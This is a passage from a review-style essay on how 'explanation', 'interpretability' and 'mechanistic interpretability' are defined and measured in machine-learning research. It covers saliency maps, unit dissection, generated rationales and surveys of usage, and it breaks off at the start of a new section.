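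A saliency map is therefore tied to the computation by construction, since it comes directly from the network's own parameters. It is easy to misread, though. Take an invented picture with two pixels, a and b, and the score

S = 3a + 5 × min(b, 1)

If a = 0.2 and b = 2, the score is 0.6 + 5 = 5.6. A slight change in a changes the score by three times as much, while a slight change in b has no effect because b is already past its limit. The saliency map will therefore show a as bright and b as black. Yet setting b to zero would cut the score to 0.6, while setting a to zero would only cut it to 5. The map correctly shows how sensitive the network is to small changes, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the network recognised the dog from pixel a.

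Gilpin, Bau and colleagues note in *Explaining Explanations* (2018) that gradients can miss important parts of the information flowing through a network, which is why later methods pass other quantities backwards instead. An older alternative is to cover parts of the picture and rerun the network to see how its output changes.

Simonyan and his co-authors tested their maps by using them to find objects. They drew a box around the region that the map picked out and entered the boxes in a 2013 competition, where 46.4% of their answers were wrong, against 29.9% for the winner. This was respectable for a network whose training data did not include the positions of objects. However, it was a test of whether the map finds the boat, and a network might recognise boats by the water around them. A map that correctly showed this would do badly in the competition. (Later experiments tested more directly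 whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned.)

Simonyan and colleagues called all this "visualisation". The word "explain" appears in their paper only in the title of a work they cite. Five years later, Gilpin and colleagues listed saliency maps under explanations of a network's processing, although researchers still made the maps in the same way.

### Interpretability as a score for each unit

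A saliency map does not show what the network does with the pixels it highlights. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) examined the network's internal units instead, in *Network Dissection*. Each unit in a convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers, called activations, which are high where the image contains what the unit responds to. *Network Dissection* defines interpretability as the degree to which single units match concepts that people have named.

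They assembled a set of pictures in which people had labelled the pixels with 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of locations, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with those labelled for each concept:

IoU = pixels in both the unit's regions and the concept's regions / pixels in either

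IoU stands for "intersection over union", and pixels are counted across the whole set of pictures. Suppose a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels, the dogs cover 15,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both. The union is 23,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,000 / 23,000, or about 0.09. Bau and his co-authors counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04, so this unit would be a dog detector. The layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

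The threshold for a match is low enough that two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels. Bau and his co-authors report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which makes the comparisons between networks more trustworthy than any single label. They also asked people whether the labels fitted the picture patches that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the method's labels fitted 71% of the units that people could interpret, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk" while a person labelled it "horizontal lines", and overlap with labelled pixels may not be enough to decide between them.

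Their most interesting experiment shows how far this sense of the word is from the others. They took a layer of 256 units and replaced the units with random mixtures of one another. In a layer with just two units, one for dogs (d) and one for cars (c), the replacements might be

(d + c)/√2 and (d − c)/√2

The next layer can recover d and c by adding and subtracting, so no information is lost and the network can give the same output for every picture. But neither new unit responds to just one concept. In the real layer, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Two networks that classify every picture identically can therefore differ greatly in interpretability in this sense. Bau and colleagues concluded that researchers have to measure it separately from accuracy.

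The label reflects the unit's activations but not what later layers do with them, so a unit could detect dogs perfectly and have no effect on the output. The score also depends on which concepts people labelled in the pictures. A unit that responds to something people would recognise gets no credit if nobody labelled that concept.

### Sentences that justify a classification

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a network to explain bird classifications in English rather than with a heat map or a list of units. They revived the distinction that Swartout had drawn for expert systems, separating introspection explanations, which describe how the network reached its output, from justification explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits that output. An introspection explanation would be "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has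 a high activation" (a filter is one of the network's units), while a justification explanation would mention the bird's red eyes. They chose to produce justifications, which they thought more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

Their sentences had to fit both the picture and the species. "A large bird with a white neck and black back" may describe the photograph well, but it could also be an albatross. A field guide's definition fits the species, but may mention a red patch that this particular bird does not have. The sentence-writing network received the picture's features and the predicted species, and training pushed it in two directions. One part of the training objective rewarded words that people had used to describe the photograph. The other rewarded sentences from which a separate program could guess the species without seeing the picture:

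reward = p(correct species | sentence)

The sentence "This is a white bird with grey wings" receives a low reward because it fits many species. A sentence that mentions a red eye usually receives a higher reward.

This design does not require the sentence to name the features that the classifier used. The classifier chooses a species before the system starts writing the sentence. The training sentences, five for each of 11,788 photographs, came from people who were describing birds and had not been asked to explain a classification. The system did not learn to write "because" but inserted it between the species name and the generated description.

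Hendricks and her co-authors also gave the network wrong species names. When they labelled pictures of two other birds as painted buntings, a brightly coloured species, the network's sentences mentioned colours that were not in the pictures. A wrong label could therefore lead the network to cite false evidence for it, which is worrying in a justification, although the picture still had some influence.

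Two experienced bird-watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full version ranked best, with an average of 2.78, where random ordering would give 3. This was only slightly better than the second-place version, which used the species name but not the photograph and averaged 2.92.

Other vision researchers used the terms differently. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017) describes the bird sentences as "post-hoc rationalizations" and uses "justification" for the different task of explaining why a picture shows one given class rather than another. A justification of "grebe" in this sense has to mention something that distinguishes it from a specific other class, such as albatross.

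### One map for deciding and another for justifying

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Attentive Explanations*, tried to offer both kinds of explanation in one system. It answers questions about pictures, such as "What is the person doing?", and uses attention, a mechanism that gives each region of the input a weight and combines the regions accordingly. The picture is divided into a grid of 14 by 14 positions, each with a list of features f and a weight α, and the weights add up to 1. The network calculates

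v = sum over positions of (α × f)

and answers from v and the question. A position with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to v. The map of weights is therefore part of the calculation, unlike a saliency map, which researchers compute afterwards. It still leaves out what the network made of the features at each position, and those features may already include information from neighbouring parts of the picture.

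Once the system has an answer, it calculates a second attention map from the picture, the question and the answer, and uses it to generate a sentence. For a picture of a skier, the map used to choose the answer covered the skis and legs, while the sentence described him as wearing skis on a snowy hill. Park and his co-authors acknowledge that the text may not reflect the decision process. In one version, they froze the answering part before training the explaining part, so the explanations could not have affected the answers.

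People were asked to mark the regions that best justified each answer, and each map was compared with these human maps using earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving weight across the picture, so a lower distance means a closer match.

| Map | Questions about pictures | Naming an activity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight everywhere | 5.56 | 4.81 |
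| Map used for deciding | 4.24 | 6.44 |
| Map used for justifying | 4.31 | 3.80 |

For activity recognition, the map used to make the decision was further from the regions people marked than a map that weighted all regions equally. Anyone who chose an explanation by its agreement with people would pick the justification map, which played no part in the decision. Park and colleagues sensibly conclude that the decision map can help with understanding and debugging the model but is not necessarily the best evidence to show a user.

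The generated sentences are harder to use for debugging than they look. When asked whether to stop at a red light, the system answered "no" and added "Because the light is green". Park and his co-authors suggest that it mistook the colour. They may be right, but the system generated the sentence after the answer, and a network that has learned what people say in support of "no" could produce it without mistaking the colour. Almost 30% of the sentences generated for questions about pictures in the validation data were exact copies of training sentences.

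### Rationales in language processing

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, describe earlier work by Zaidan and colleagues (2007) in which people marked rationales in texts and researchers used them as extra training data to improve predictions. These rationales explain why a person would give the label. They may steer the classifier towards the marked words, but the classifier can still rely on others.

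Lei and his co-authors reversed the arrangement. Their model has to find rationales by itself, without seeing any that people have marked, and then predict from them. It consists of a generator, which reads a text and selects some of its words, and an encoder, which receives only the selected words. They trained both parts together to keep this cost low:

cost = (prediction error)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

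A switch is a place where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity matter, respectively. In a ten-word sentence, selecting words 3, 4 and 5 creates two switches, while selecting words 2, 4 and 6 creates six. Both selections contain three words, but the second has a higher penalty because it has more switches. The model therefore tends to select short phrases rather than scattered words.

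"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" tested its method on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other qualities. A good rationale for a five-star appearance rating would be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". When predicting appearance, the best version selected 14% of the words, and about 96% of these were in sentences that people had marked as about appearance. An attention-based model reached about 81%.

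The encoder sees only the selected words, so if they do not mention smell, it cannot have used the review's words about smell. But the generator reads the whole review, and the rationale does not explain why it selected those words. Because the two parts learn together, they could in principle develop a code in which the generator selects "the" for good beers and "a" for bad ones. The encoder would then predict well from a single word, but a reader would learn nothing from it. The training objective does not rule this out, although the beer results suggest that the model mostly found sensible phrases.

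The model is also difficult to train because it has to search so many possible selections. An average review in the data has about 145 words, which allows 2¹⁴⁵ selections. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) starts from the same two-part model and cites this difficulty. By then, faithfulness by construction had become an explicit aim. Other researchers turned the requirement that a rationale be enough for the prediction into a score for rationales from any source.

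Lei and colleagues use "justifications" and "rationales" as synonyms. So in the same year, "justification" meant the text that a prediction rested on in natural language processing, while in image classification it meant a sentence that did not have to describe the decision.

### Written explanations and the order of writing

The reason for a label is not always stated in the input. A text may imply that a man is outdoors by saying that he is surfing, without containing any word for "outdoors". In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) therefore collected free-text explanations for a set of 570,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the explanation reads "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

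The people who wrote these explanations saw the correct label first. They highlighted the words they thought essential, then wrote a sentence that used at least half of them. They were therefore justifying a label someone else had supplied, and a model trained on their sentences learns to do the same.

Camburu and her co-authors had good reason to want more than labels, because the second sentence of a pair often reveals the label. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", for example, appear mostly in contradictions. A network given only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right, but its explanations scored less than 7 out of 100. Correct explanations are evidently much harder to produce by such shortcuts. However, a model that writes a correct explanation did not necessarily use it to choose the label.

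Whether it did depends on the order of the steps, and Camburu and her co-authors built both versions.

| | Label first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the label classifier | Both sentences | The explanation only |
| Correct labels | 83.96% | 81.71% |
| Score for correct explanations | 34.68% | 64.27% |
| Label depends on the explanation | No | Yes |

They scored explanations by hand on the first 100 test pairs. The label-first score covers only pairs with a correct label, and the explanation-first column gives the better of two versions. The explanation-first network was about two points less accurate than the label-first network, but its explanation score was nearly twice as high. It also differed in that it trained only on writing explanations and had an attention mechanism. A version without attention had an explanation score of 49.8%.

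Camburu and colleagues conclude that a correct label from the explanation-first model is more likely to rest on the right reasons. That seems fair, although the label could depend on the explanation's wording rather than its argument. They found that a network could recover the label from a human explanation alone about 97% of the time, and some of that accuracy may come from phrasing. Annotators often wrote "just because" for pairs in which the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second. The researchers filtered out the most formulaic explanations, but subtler habits could remain.

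Language researchers still use these forms of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (July 2026) studies highlighted words, free-text explanations and chains of thought. It treats utility as a criterion alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps the user achieve a goal, such as deciding when to rely on an answer. The paper also describes highlights that link pairs of words. These can show that the match between a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence mattered, which highlighting each name separately does not.

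A chain of thought comes before the answer, like the explanation in Camburu's explanation-first model. But the language model still has the question as input when it generates the answer, so the answer need not depend on the chain of thought. The two are therefore less closely tied than explanation and answer are in Lei's model or Camburu's explanation-first model.

### From circuits in vision to "mechanistic interpretability"

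Some vision researchers had become dissatisfied with both saliency maps and short explanations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI proposed studying a network neuron by neuron and weight by weight, as a biologist studies an organism. They worked on an image classifier called InceptionV1.

Their basic objects are features and circuits. A feature is something in the picture that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to. A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, one neuron responds to cars. Its weights show that it responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Network Dissection might simply label this neuron "car", whereas Olah and his co-authors wanted to know how the network builds the car detector and which later neurons use it.

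"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. "Curve Circuits" described the algorithm behind neurons that respond to curves, then used that description to set all the weights of a replacement by hand. The replacement behaved much like the original. This is stronger evidence than overlap with labelled pixels, but it covers a very small part of the network.

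Some neurons had several unrelated meanings. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The next layer also spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

The essay's contributions note mentions Olah's attempts to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides for a vision audience, Olah asked whether people could reverse engineer neural networks and remarked that this "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". In 2022, Olah developed the comparison with a compiled computer program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The parameters correspond to the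 program's instructions and the activations to its memory, and the reverse engineer has to work out what each variable stands for without the programmer's names.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term's later history. Olah had coined it to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. That contrast made sense in computer vision. In 2021 the circuits researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, whose neurons, attention and internal representations others had been studying for about five years. Most of the newcomers came from outside language research, and many joined because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival. They published on blogs and forums that the earlier researchers did not read, and some of those researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods.

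As a result, Saphra and Wiegreffe found the term in use in four senses.

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, between input and output |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that grew up around the term |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models |

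One example of the narrow technical sense is the induction head. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some of its attention components find an earlier "A" and others read what followed it. Network Dissection would fit only the broad technical sense, because it matches activations to labelled concepts without testing what the activations cause. Some researchers want a still narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The induction head explanation does not meet this definition, because it does not cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

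The cultural senses of "mechanistic" are about people, so they produce odd classifications. In an influential guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, counted activation patching as mechanistic. This technique copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Nanda credited it to a paper called ROME but classed the paper as not mechanistic. Gradient-based attribution, the method the term was meant to exclude, has also returned as one of the community's tools.

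Saphra and Wiegreffe add that researchers from the older language-processing community adopted the label partly because it attracted students and funding. Both had published in that community, and some of their evidence comes from social media posts, so their account is a history written by participants. However, their examples of inconsistent use are easy to check and do not depend on which side one takes.

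### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Recent definitions have not converged, although several return to the core technical meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, and says that the field stands out mainly for this ambition and its motivation in AI safety. This definition is also partly cultural, because it refers to researchers' motivation.

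*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field more strictly, as the study of explanations of neural networks that are "model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic, and falsifiable". Roughly, the explanations must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, describe the process from end to end and be open to refutation. The definition deliberately excludes concept-based interpretability, which starts from concepts people already have and looks for them in the network. It would therefore exclude a method such as Network Dissection.

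Anthropic emphasises opening the black box. In a 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to do this and "understand all its pieces". The company's published work is more modest than that goal. The experiment that swapped the features for Texas and California meets the narrow technical sense because the researchers intervened inside the model. It accounts for part of one answer and would probably not count as a complete path from input to output. The natural language autoencoders that Šekrst and Geld criticised fit only the broad technical sense, unless researchers also test the descriptions by intervening.

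### What counts as an explanation, and for whom

Gilpin and colleagues distinguish explanations of a network's processing (why did this input lead to that output?), explanations of its representations (what information does the network contain?), and systems that produce their own explanations. Vision researchers have worked on all three, while the language datasets and models described above mostly concern single outputs. The intended readers of explanations also differ between the two fields.

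| Work | What counts as the explanation | Tie to the computation | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues | A map of influential pixels | Calculated from the network, for small changes only | Researchers |
| Bau and colleagues | A concept's name for a unit | Measured from activations, without their effects | Researchers comparing networks |
| Hendricks and colleagues | A sentence about visible evidence | None guaranteed | Non-experts |
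| Park and colleagues | A sentence and two attention maps | Only the deciding map affects the answer | Users and developers |
| Zaidan and colleagues | Words that a person marked | None guaranteed | The training of a classifier |
| Lei and colleagues | Words that the model selected | The prediction uses only these words | People checking a prediction |
| Camburu and colleagues | A written reason | Only if the model writes it before the label | End users |
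| Olah and colleagues | A circuit of features and weights | Read from the weights and tested by changing them | Researchers |

Explanations written for non-experts tend to have the weakest ties to the model's computation. Lei's rationales are an exception, since they are readable and the prediction depends on them, but they require a model built for the purpose. Researchers in the two traditions also disagree about length. Lei and his co-authors penalise every additional word because they assume that short rationales are interpretable. Olah warns that people who want a short explanation should not expect one from mechanistic interpretability, which he thinks will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated computer program.

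## Counts of published usage and interviews with practitioners

Saphra and Wiegreffe worked out the senses of "mechanistic" from examples they chose. Other researchers have tried to measure how people use the vocabulary of explanation, by searching and labelling large numbers of papers or by interviewing people who work with explanation methods. Their results leave little doubt that usage is inconsistent, but they are much less reliable on how inconsistent it is or which usage is most common.

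### The words around "explain" in four fields

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) searched the 2007 to 2016 proceedings of conferences in four fields. They looked for words containing "explain" or "explanation" for explainability, "interpret" for interpretability and "compreh" for comprehensibility. They then collected the words that appeared unusually often within 20 words of a match.

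| Field | Conferences | Words near the matches |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | ACL | features, examples, words |
| Neural networks | NIPS | methods, algorithms, results |
| Computer vision | ICCV and ECCV | images, objects, using |
| Cognitive science | COGSCI | participant, task, effect |

Cognitive scientists used "explain" far more often than researchers in the other three fields. But they try to explain the mind, so many of these matches probably aren't about explaining a computer model. Doran and colleagues suggest that language researchers used features and examples to account for decisions, while neural-network researchers wanted to show how a system turns inputs into outputs. That reading is tentative because it comes from word clouds, in which more common words appear larger, and because "methods" and "results" are common in papers on neural networks anyway.

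Matching parts of words also finds irrelevant papers and misses relevant ones. "Compreh" matches "comprehensive experiments", "interpret" matches the programs called interpreters, and "explain" matches the statistical term "explained variance". The search misses work that uses another word, such as the first saliency maps, which Simonyan and colleagues called "visualisation".

Doran and colleagues are also somewhat unclear about what they searched. Their abstract mentions paper titles, but their description of the method mentions corpora of papers. The second is more likely to be right, since few titles are long enough for a 20-word window to make sense.

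### Lists of who treats the terms as synonyms

Reading the definitions avoids false matches, but someone has to choose which ones to read. Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, collected dictionary entries and hand-picked quotations for "transparency", "intelligibility", "interpretability" and "explainability", but did not count anything. All five quotations under "explainability" contain "interpretable" or "interpretability", and in one of them Miller equates interpretability with explainability. Clinciu and Hastie still conclude that interpreting a model and explaining its behaviour are fundamentally different activities. They warn against using such terms interchangeably and recommend an empirical analysis of papers as future work.

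Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, tried to write a vocabulary that technical and social scientists could share. They invited 18 experts to an online round table in April 2021 and covered eight disciplines, including law, sociology and healthcare research. They reviewed earlier papers and named six that equate "interpretable" with "explainable" and eight that separate them, and they infer from this that separating the terms is more popular among researchers.

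Graziani and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive, and at least two of its entries are doubtful. It puts Clinciu and Hastie among those who equate the terms, despite their warning against doing so. It puts Lipton among those who separate them, although Graziani and colleagues cite him in their introduction as an example of interchangeable use. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, gives a similar list with the opposite majority, in which three works distinguish the terms and five use them interchangeably or treat the distinction as secondary. Neither list is a random sample, so neither shows whether most researchers distinguish the terms.

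The round table is more useful on differences between professions. Graziani and colleagues read "transparent" in EU legislation as providing meaningful information about a system's underlying logic. Developers use the word for a system whose mechanics they can follow. In judging how transparent a car is, developers would think of the pistons, while legislators would think of whether the driver knows how to start, steer and stop it.

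*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) quotes a UK policy report on AI whose expert witnesses variously used the terms "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", sometimes interchangeably. The report itself used "intelligibility" for the broader issue.

### How often papers define or test what they claim

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues made the most recent large count in *Position* (2026). They selected 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims.

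| Claim in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Tests the faithfulness of explanations | 56% |
| Includes a study with users | 11% |
| Gives a formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |

To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 of the questions themselves and agreed with it on 22. An error rate of 12% could account for the entire finding that 11% of papers contain a formal definition, if the model wrongly reported a definition in about one paper in eight. That probably didn't happen, because the same procedure found no formal definitions in papers from the 2025 vision conference CVPR and found them in only 3.6% of those from the language conference ACL. Still, 25 checks spread over 20 questions give little idea of the model's accuracy on any one question.

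Many of the remaining 89% of authors may have defined their terms in ordinary words, so the low figure also does not mean that they all left them undefined. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a good problem statement does not have to be purely mathematical.

Counting verbal definitions is harder because someone has to decide when two of them differ. Altukhi and Pradhan (2025), in *Systematic Literature Review*, report 15 distinct definitions of explainable AI in 19 papers on education. Three of the 15 have nearly the same wording, to the effect that human experts can understand the results. Another describes a technique for analysing how an individual student learns, which is an application rather than a definition. The count of 15 therefore overstates the disagreement at least somewhat.

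*Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* reviews 25 papers and reports that work on brain images almost always defined explainability by whichever method the researchers had used, most often a feature-attribution method such as SHAP or LIME. Such a definition gives readers no way to tell when the method has failed to explain the model.

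Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, counted words in the definitions given by 100 articles that report user studies. "Understand" was common in definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI" (explainable AI). "Trust" and "transparency" stood out only in definitions of XAI, and "justification" only in definitions of "explanation", where it appeared three times. Few of the counts cover "justification", and three occurrences cannot show whether those authors meant an account of how the system reached its output or a reason to accept it.

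The result of a count can also depend heavily on the search. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases suggesting tests on people. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128 included such a test. That is 0.7% of the total, compared with the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found at the conferences they studied.

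The choice of papers may explain some of the gap, but the search phrase probably matters too. It required "human" or "user" to come just before a word such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "interview". "Study" was not among those words, so an abstract that said only "we conducted a user study" would not have matched. 128 is therefore better read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search had missed nine such papers in ten, the share would rise only to 7%.

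### What researchers study under the name of interpretability

Another approach is to sort papers by method and ignore their definitions. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, retrieved 14,676 papers that seemed to be about interpreting models of text. A language model kept 2,009 as relevant and labelled each one by method. One of the two researchers checked 100 papers by hand and found that over 90% of the labels for each property were correct.

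In language processing, the share of papers on feature attribution fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, while the share on explanations in words, including chains of thought, rose from about 10% to about 25%. Studies of how a model's internal components work were roughly five times as common in language processing as in other fields. In healthcare, where patients and therapists want to understand individual decisions, researchers more often explained single outputs. A doctor and a language researcher may therefore mean different kinds of work by "interpretability", even if they accept the same definition.

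These shares depend on what Calderon and Reichart counted as interpretability. They included any approach that gives insight into a mechanism of the system, even sets of test questions that compare a model's performance on different groups of people. Requiring an account of how the model reaches its outputs would exclude papers on such test sets and change the percentages.

### Citations between fields

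Differences in vocabulary might matter less if researchers read work from other fields. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) examines who cites whom in a collection of 5,199 papers from through the end of 2022. Jacovi started with papers whose titles and abstracts matched at least two of 20 keywords, then added others from existing reading lists and from the papers' citations.

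Computer science papers in this collection cited its psychology papers more often than psychology papers cited computer science. Most citations between medicine and computer science came from medical papers. Computer scientists also relied on a few works from some fields. Ten works received 32% of their citations to philosophy, and one article, "Accountable Algorithms", received 44% of their citations to law.

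Jacovi writes that the field has converged around keywords that make its papers easier to find. Researchers who use the same keywords could still disagree deeply about what they mean. His keywords include both "interpretability" and "explainability", so his collection of papers does not show which term a field prefers. He also warns that the collection favours computer science and papers that use his keywords.

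Citing a paper does not show that an author took up its ideas. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues read, 11 cited a 2017 survey, co-written by Miller, that had criticised the lack of testing with people. Six of the 11 ran such a test, about the same rate as among the other papers.

### Interviews and questionnaires

Interviewers can ask people what they mean by a term, which is not possible with a keyword search. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists from industry and universities between December 2023 and September 2024. They asked them to define "explainability" and "interpretability" and to say how the two differ.

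Seven of the 15 said the terms could be used interchangeably. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, and ten tied interpretability to its internals. At least two of the seven must therefore also have tied explainability to outputs. People may well use two words as synonyms in conversation but distinguish them when an interviewer asks them to.

The researchers' answers varied more than those of the practitioners, who used simpler and more consistent terms. Perhaps researchers have read more of the competing definitions. But the comparison covers only 15 people, and the paper gives the split as five researchers and ten practitioners in one place and six and nine in another.

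The 15 participants were not a random sample. Dhaini and colleagues approached 94 people, partly through existing contacts, and 14 agreed to take part; a referral added one more. Even in a random sample, seven out of 15 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 25% to 70%. Dhaini and colleagues caution against generalising from the percentages.

*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* reports that Linardatos and colleagues draw the majority's distinction almost the other way round, relating interpretability to the intuition behind a model's outputs and explainability to its internal logic. The claim in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* that "a fuzzy notion of what they mean is not a subject in dispute" is therefore fair for the general idea that both words concern people understanding models, but not for the difference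 between them. A developer who promises a client "explainability" could have either sense in mind.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Eleven of Dhaini's 15 interviewees said their explanation methods were insufficient for their goals. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods, and 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Both results can be true, because a method can help without being sufficient. Satisfied users may also have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so some of them may have been helped by explanations that were wrong.

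Brennen (2020), in *What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"*, consulted 60 stakeholders and found that inconsistent terminology was hindering discussion. The stakeholders also wanted explanations for different purposes, including debugging models, understanding bias and building trust. Some of the variation in usage may therefore come from differences in what people want, which would remain even if they agreed on a word.

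### From common usage to a definition

Some authors use counts to argue for a definition. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* treats interpretability as the broader concept that includes explainability. One reason it gives is that Adadi and Berrada's literature search found "interpretability" to be the more common term in computer science, so fewer people would have to change their usage. This is a sensible practical reason for choosing a label, but it has no bearing on whether the concept is coherent or whether anyone can test if a model has the property.

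A regulator drafting a rule that requires explanations would still want to know the common usage, because it is evidence of how lenders will read the rule. If most loan officers would call the savings remark an "explanation", for instance, the regulator would have to specify whether such remarks satisfy the rule.

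## Competing definitions and the arguments for them

The regulator would still have to choose a definition even with a perfect count of published usage, because a popular definition can produce odd results when applied to an actual model. Three models make good tests: the lender's formula, 3L + D − 2Y > 3; the lender's neural network, with ten million parameters; and a large decision tree in which every applicant answers 20 yes-or-no questions, each chosen according to the answers so far. The tree has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible endpoints and contains 1,048,575 questions.

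### Lipton's several notions

Lipton argued that "interpretability" covers several ideas, and complained that papers kept claiming models were interpretable without defining the term. He divided these ideas into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Transparency comes in three forms, which give different results for the three models.

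| Form | What it requires | Credit formula | Large tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole model in reasonable time | Yes | For one applicant only | No |
| Decomposability | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive description | Yes | Yes | For the inputs only |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand how the training procedure behaves | Yes | Partly | No |

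The tree is an awkward case for simulatability. A clerk who takes ten seconds over each question can process an applicant in three minutes and twenty seconds, but would need about four months of nonstop work to read the whole tree. With the network, the clerk would need almost four months for a single applicant. Lipton noticed that a tree's size can grow much faster than the time it takes to get an answer from it. He suggested that simulatability might be two properties, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation behind each prediction.

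In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) doubt that following the steps amounts to understanding. They cite the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing the language. Similarly, the clerk could work through the tree's 20 questions correctly every time without knowing what sort of person is refused.

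The tree does better on decomposability, since anyone can understand a question such as "does she have more than two late payments?" But a question near the bottom applies only to people who gave one particular series of 19 answers, and the reason for including it may be hard to explain. A very small model can also fail this test. If the lender replaced L with a score another program computed from 40 account statistics, the arithmetic would be just as easy, but nobody could say what the late-payment term now meant. Lipton also warns against trusting weights that look intuitive. The weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk might be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs include old age and infancy. The coefficient on debt similarly changed sign when income was added to the regression on six borrowers.

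Algorithmic transparency matters to a lender that retrains its model every month without human supervision, but it would not help a refused applicant. Training a linear model will provably reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, while deep networks have no such guarantee. Tree-growing programs usually pick the question that best separates the examples at each step, which is easy to follow but may not produce the best tree.

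Lipton uses these distinctions to argue that linear models are not always more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are clearly better in algorithmic transparency. But to predict as well as a deep network, they often need many inputs or heavily processed ones, whereas a network can use raw data that people recognise. Lipton cites his own work on clinical records, where linear models could approach the accuracy of a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step) only by giving up decomposability.

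The argument shows that a linear model is not necessarily interpretable. It is weaker as a defence of neural networks, because decomposability requires more than meaningful inputs, and the numbers in a network's middle layers still have no obvious description. For a model as small as the credit formula, the usual belief that linear models are easier to interpret is correct.

People are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but nobody can step through what happened in his brain, and Lipton points out that people may decide by one process and explain by another. If the officer counts as interpretable because he can explain himself, then so does a network with a good explanation method. For instance, the lender could show the applicant the past cases that the network represents as most similar to hers. This might be informative, although the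 network's calculation would remain as obscure as before.

### Definitions based on what a person learns

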